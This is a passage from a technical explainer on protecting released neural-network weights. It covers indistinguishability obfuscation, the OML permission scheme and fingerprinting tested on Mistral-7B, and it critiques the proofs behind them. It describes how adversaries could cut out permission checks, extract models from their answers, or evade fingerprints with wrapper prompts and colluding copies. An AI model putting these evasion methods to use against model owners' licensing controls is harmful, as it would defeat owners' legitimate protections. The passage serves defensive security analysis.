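If problems such as factoring are hard, the impossibility also holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough, so it is a neuron with a step activation function. Two ReLU neurons can compute the same function when the total z is a whole number, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 1 if z is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Someone could therefore build a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers that no virtual black-box obfuscator can hide.

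Such a network would be highly artificial. An image classifier doesn't take programs as input, and *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) argues that practical programs are unlikely to reveal their internal state in the way the counterexample does. The theorem rules out a tool that provides this guarantee for every network. An owner might still be able to hide a particular trained model, but would need an argument specific to that kind of model to support the claim.

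Some functions are easy to obfuscate because queries already reveal them. If an algorithm can learn a function exactly from queries, the owner can run that algorithm and release its output, which reveals nothing that the answers don't. The small ReLU networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted come close to this case. The owner of such a network could extract it from the network's answers and publish the result, which would be nearly a perfect virtual black box but would still expose the model.

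### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof doesn't rule out. Suppose C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input. An obfuscator meets the new definition if, for every efficient adversary A,

|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

A method too slow for practical use shows that an obfuscator can hide which of several equivalent circuits of the same size the owner started from. It goes through all circuits of the same size as the original circuit, C, in dictionary order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. The output is therefore the same whichever of the equivalent circuits the owner started from.

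When applied to weights, iO hides which of several equivalent networks the owner trained. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) compute the same function, so their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable once the networks are padded to the same size. iO also hides the original order of a layer's neurons, but shuffling them does that too.

For many ReLU networks of a fixed architecture, an owner could meet the iO definition by rescaling each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, sorting the neurons, and publishing the result. Both networks above become 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). Whenever reordering and rescaling are the only ways to get an equivalent network, all the equivalents reduce to the same form, so the published weights don't reveal which one the owner started with. The result is still an ordinary model that anyone can read, copy and fine-tune.

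### The best possible obfuscation

The tidying trick works only for plain networks. An obfuscator that handles every circuit gives a stronger guarantee. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved in 2007 that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to "best-possible obfuscation", as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. This means that the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of a given size that computes the same function. Barak and colleagues prove a similar result in four steps:

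1. Take any other obfuscator O′, and let q be the size of O′(C).
2. Pad C with useless gates until its size is also q.
3. The padded C and O′(C) now have the same size and function, so iO(padded C) and iO(O′(C)) are indistinguishable.
4. Anyone who has O′(C) can compute iO(O′(C)) for themselves. Whatever an adversary learns from iO(padded C), they could therefore have learned from O′(C).

If any obfuscation method can hide which public base model an owner started from, even one not yet invented, then indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) with enough padding hides it too. But if every program that computes the model's function reveals the base model, iO also reveals it. Nobody knows how much even the least revealing program would reveal about a trained network.

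### From circuits to neural networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe how an honest developer could apply iO to a network. The developer trains the network as usual, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, converts the result back to a neural network and releases it. They prove that this works if iO exists for Boolean circuits, but call their constructions "purely theoretical".

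The existence of iO was long in doubt, and more than a decade passed before Sanjam Garg and others proposed the first candidate for all circuits. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from assumptions that *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) describes as long-studied and well-founded. Other candidates are meant to resist quantum computers. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) reports that one of these relies partly on a new problem called Equivocal LWE. Because the problem is new, cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it.

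The growth in program size is a much bigger obstacle for model owners. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into one of size about s^10.92, which researchers later reduced to s⁵. At s⁵, a program with 1,000 gates grows to about 10¹⁵ gates. If each weight counted as a single gate, a model with 7 billion weights would grow to about 10⁴⁹. This is an underestimate, because multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the usual method takes over a thousand gates.

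These growth rates leave out constant factors and don't apply to the newest methods. The 2021 construction has polynomial overhead, which can still be enormous. Diamond iO, a 2025 design, replaces a computationally demanding encryption step with simpler matrix operations. The size of the obfuscated circuit still grows polynomially with the size of the original, far more than the few per cent of overhead a customer would accept for a language model.

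### A model that needs permission

An obfuscated model still runs for anyone who has the file. OML, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, is meant to give the owner control over each use as well. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means that the model enforces the owner's rules. A user would run an OML model M_oml in three steps:

1. Compute h(x), a short code that commits the user to the input x, and send it to the owner.
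2. If the owner approves, receive a token p, which the owner makes from h(x) with a secret key.
3. Run M_oml(x, p) locally.

The output must be within a distance ε_utility of the original model's output, M(x), if the token is right, and more than ε_robust away from M(x) if the token is wrong, where ε_robust > ε_utility.

Users can keep their data on their own machines, but they need to contact the owner for every input. Two of OML's aims also conflict, because if h(x) hides the input, the owner can charge for each request but can't see whether it is harmful.

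Cheng and colleagues define security with two games. In both, the adversary receives M_oml and can get tokens for N inputs. The owner then draws a new input x* at random.

- **Model extraction:** before seeing x*, the adversary produces a stand-alone model M′, and wins if M′(x*) is within ε_utility of M(x*).
- **Permission forgery:** the adversary sees x* and produces a token p*, and wins if M_oml(x*, p*) is within ε_utility of M(x*).

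These games are about behaviour, so an owner can't pass them by shuffling neurons. However, they use a single test input, so an adversary can win by luck. If a classifier outputs "yes" half the time, a program that always outputs "yes" wins the extraction game half the time. An owner should therefore compare the adversary's success with what the adversary could achieve without the release, for example with a public base model.

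### Cutting out the check

The obvious design verifies the token as a digital signature and then runs an ordinary model. An adversary can delete the instruction that checks the signature and keep the model, without forging a signature or requesting a token.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check has to be entangled with the model's own computation. In one of their designs, the program computes v, which is 1 for a valid token and 0 otherwise, and every ReLU becomes max(z, 1 − v). With a valid token this is the normal max(z, 0), but with an invalid one it raises every value below 1 to 1, which ruins the output.

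Anyone who understands the program can still undo this easily. Because v is 1 for every valid token, the adversary can replace it with 1 everywhere and recover the ordinary network. The design relies on conventional software obfuscation to hide where the program computes v. Cheng and colleagues themselves expect a dedicated team to break such obfuscation eventually.

### Impossibility against an unlimited adversary

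The first of OML's three theorems is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the adversary can request a token for each one and store all the answers in a table. Otherwise, they can collect random examples and fit a model to them, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

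The proof is sound but has little relevance to real attacks. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour, the table would have about 10^7,398 entries. If the owner used digital signatures, an adversary with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the owner's tokens, because the adversary could try every possible token until one passed the check.

### The construction from iO

According to the second theorem, iO is enough to build a secure OML scheme, provided nobody can forge the owner's signatures. The owner writes a program that outputs M(x) if the token is a valid signature on h(x), and noise otherwise, then applies iO to the whole program. The proof treats the two games separately.

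Cheng and colleagues argue that an adversary who gets a good output on a new input must have forged a signature, because the token passed the check. This argument holds only if h never gives two inputs the same code in practice and the noise is never close to the correct answer by chance. A yes-or-no classifier has trouble meeting the second condition. If the noise is always "no", any token works whenever the correct answer is "no". If the program instead gives the wrong answer to every request without a valid token, the adversary can reverse its answers and win the extraction game.

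The argument about extraction has a more serious gap. Cheng and colleagues compare the program with an equivalent one in which the check and the model are thoroughly entangled. By iO, the two obfuscated programs are indistinguishable, so a method that removes the check from one must also work on the other. They say this is a contradiction because nobody can separate the check from the entangled version. But iO implies only that the method works equally well on both, not that it fails on either, which is what they needed to prove.

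The theorem also doesn't limit how easily someone can learn the model from its answers. Suppose M multiplies ten inputs by ten secret weights and adds the results. Ten authorised answers are enough to solve for all the weights, however well the owner obfuscates the program.

The best-possible result supports a weaker claim. If some program of a given size computes the same function and resists extraction, then a suitably padded version of the simple program also resists extraction once it is obfuscated with iO. The owner still has to show that the first program exists.

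Differing-inputs obfuscation, a stronger kind defined by Barak and colleagues, would close more of the gap. Anyone who can distinguish two programs obfuscated this way can also find an input on which the originals differ. A program of the same size that contains no model and always outputs noise would differ from the OML program only on valid tokens, which an adversary can't find without the owner's help. The adversary therefore couldn't tell the released file from one with no model in it.

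If the adversary has tokens for N inputs chosen in advance, the comparison program can store those N answers in a table. The file would then reveal nothing useful beyond those answers. But this assumption is much stronger than iO, and cryptographers have reasons to doubt that it can hold for every program.

### How many answers are too many

The third theorem concerns the number of authorised answers. It assumes that the adversary knows a class of models that contains M. The class has pseudo-dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns its members can fit. For models that just add up weighted inputs, d is the number of weights. The adversary collects N random inputs with their answers and picks the model in the class that fits them best. If

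N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's average squared error is at most ε.

With N examples, the difference between a model's average error on the examples and on new inputs is at most √((d + log(1/δ))/N), up to a constant, for every model in the class at once. Since M is in the class and fits the examples perfectly, the best-fitting model has zero error on them. Its error on new inputs is therefore at most that square root, and setting the square root equal to ε and solving for N gives the bound.

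For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 10 million answers, multiplied by the unknown constant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep N below a limit of this kind. This is correct as a minimum precaution, because the attack succeeds above the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that the attack fails below it. For example, a model that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs has d = 1,000, and an adversary can solve for its weights from 1,000 suitable answers, so a limit of 5 million answers wouldn't protect it.

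Even for random examples, the bound can be much too high. A remark in the same appendix gives a rate of about (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε for yes-or-no classifiers. With the same numbers, that is about 460,000 answers before constants, less than a twentieth of the bound. An adversary who knows the public base model can use even fewer answers by considering only small changes to that model, which form a class with a much lower d.

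However, the theorem doesn't account for computing time. Finding the best-fitting neural network can be very hard, so an adversary with enough answers may still fail to build a copy.

Cheng and colleagues use the same theory to estimate the cost of stealing a model protected by Melange, a hybrid design that runs some layers in a TEE or encrypts them. They multiply the price of each query by the minimum number of queries needed to learn the protected layers, and call the result a provable lower limit, whatever method the attacker uses. But minimum sample sizes in learning theory usually apply to the hardest model to learn in a class. A particular model may be much easier to learn, especially for an attacker who has its public base model.

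### Fingerprints as a fallback

None of the provable approaches is practical for a large model without special hardware. Cheng and colleagues estimate that fully homomorphic encryption often makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The version of OML that they built, OML 1.0, releases the weights in plain form and tries to detect misuse afterwards.

Before release, the owner fine-tunes the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, known as fingerprints. A company that hosts the model signs a licence, deposits money, and agrees to get permission for every query. Inspectors pose as customers and send the secret prompts. If the service gives a secret response without a matching permission on record, the company loses its deposit.

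If a host skips permission for a share α of its queries and the owner tests n fingerprints, the host's chance of escaping detection is (1 − α)ⁿ. A host that skips permission for 1.4% of its queries has about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of escaping a test of 1,024 working fingerprints. But inspectors can only test services they can reach, so they can't catch someone who runs the model privately.

A fingerprint has to change the model's answers, which gives it an advantage over a hidden mark that leaves them all the same. Barak and colleagues prove that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would defeat even a very weak form of such a hidden mark. The marked program and a padded unmarked one compute the same function, so nobody can tell them apart after obfuscation. This argument does not apply to a mark that changes the answer to a secret prompt, because the two programs then compute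 different functions.

Cheng and colleagues tested fingerprints on Mistral-7B. They could add as many as 1,024 while keeping the model's accuracy close to the original. They then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on 50,000 ordinary instructions, as a customer might, and counted how many fingerprints still worked.

| Fingerprints added | Working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
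| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

With 712 fingerprints left, the host who skips 1.4% of permissions has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection. This test used fine-tuning that wasn't meant to erase the fingerprints, so it doesn't measure resistance to a deliberate attack.

A host can also disable fingerprints by adding instructions around each prompt. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, only 47% of fingerprints still worked after such additions. Training the fingerprints with similar additions raised this to 98% without reducing accuracy. In the base version, the same training raised the share from 62% to 99% but lowered the accuracy score from 0.55 to 0.46. A host can also filter out prompts that look unnatural, and each fingerprint works only once because testing it reveals it to the host.

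Several customers whose copies contain different fingerprints can cooperate to avoid detection. They run every prompt through all their copies and refuse to answer when the copies disagree. Cheng and colleagues propose giving some customers the same fingerprints. To catch two cooperating customers, for example, the owner divides all customers into three groups and makes three fingerprints, leaving each one out of a different group's copies. At least one group contains neither of the two customers, so both their copies contain the fingerprint left out of that group and give the same response to it. The owner can then rule out everyone in that group and repeat with new groups.

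This scheme works if the customers answer only when their copies agree, or if they take a majority vote among a limited number of copies. If they use other strategies when their copies disagree, no set of fingerprints guarantees that the owner can identify them all. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that would probably identify at least one of them, but they acknowledge that it needs too many fingerprints to be practical.
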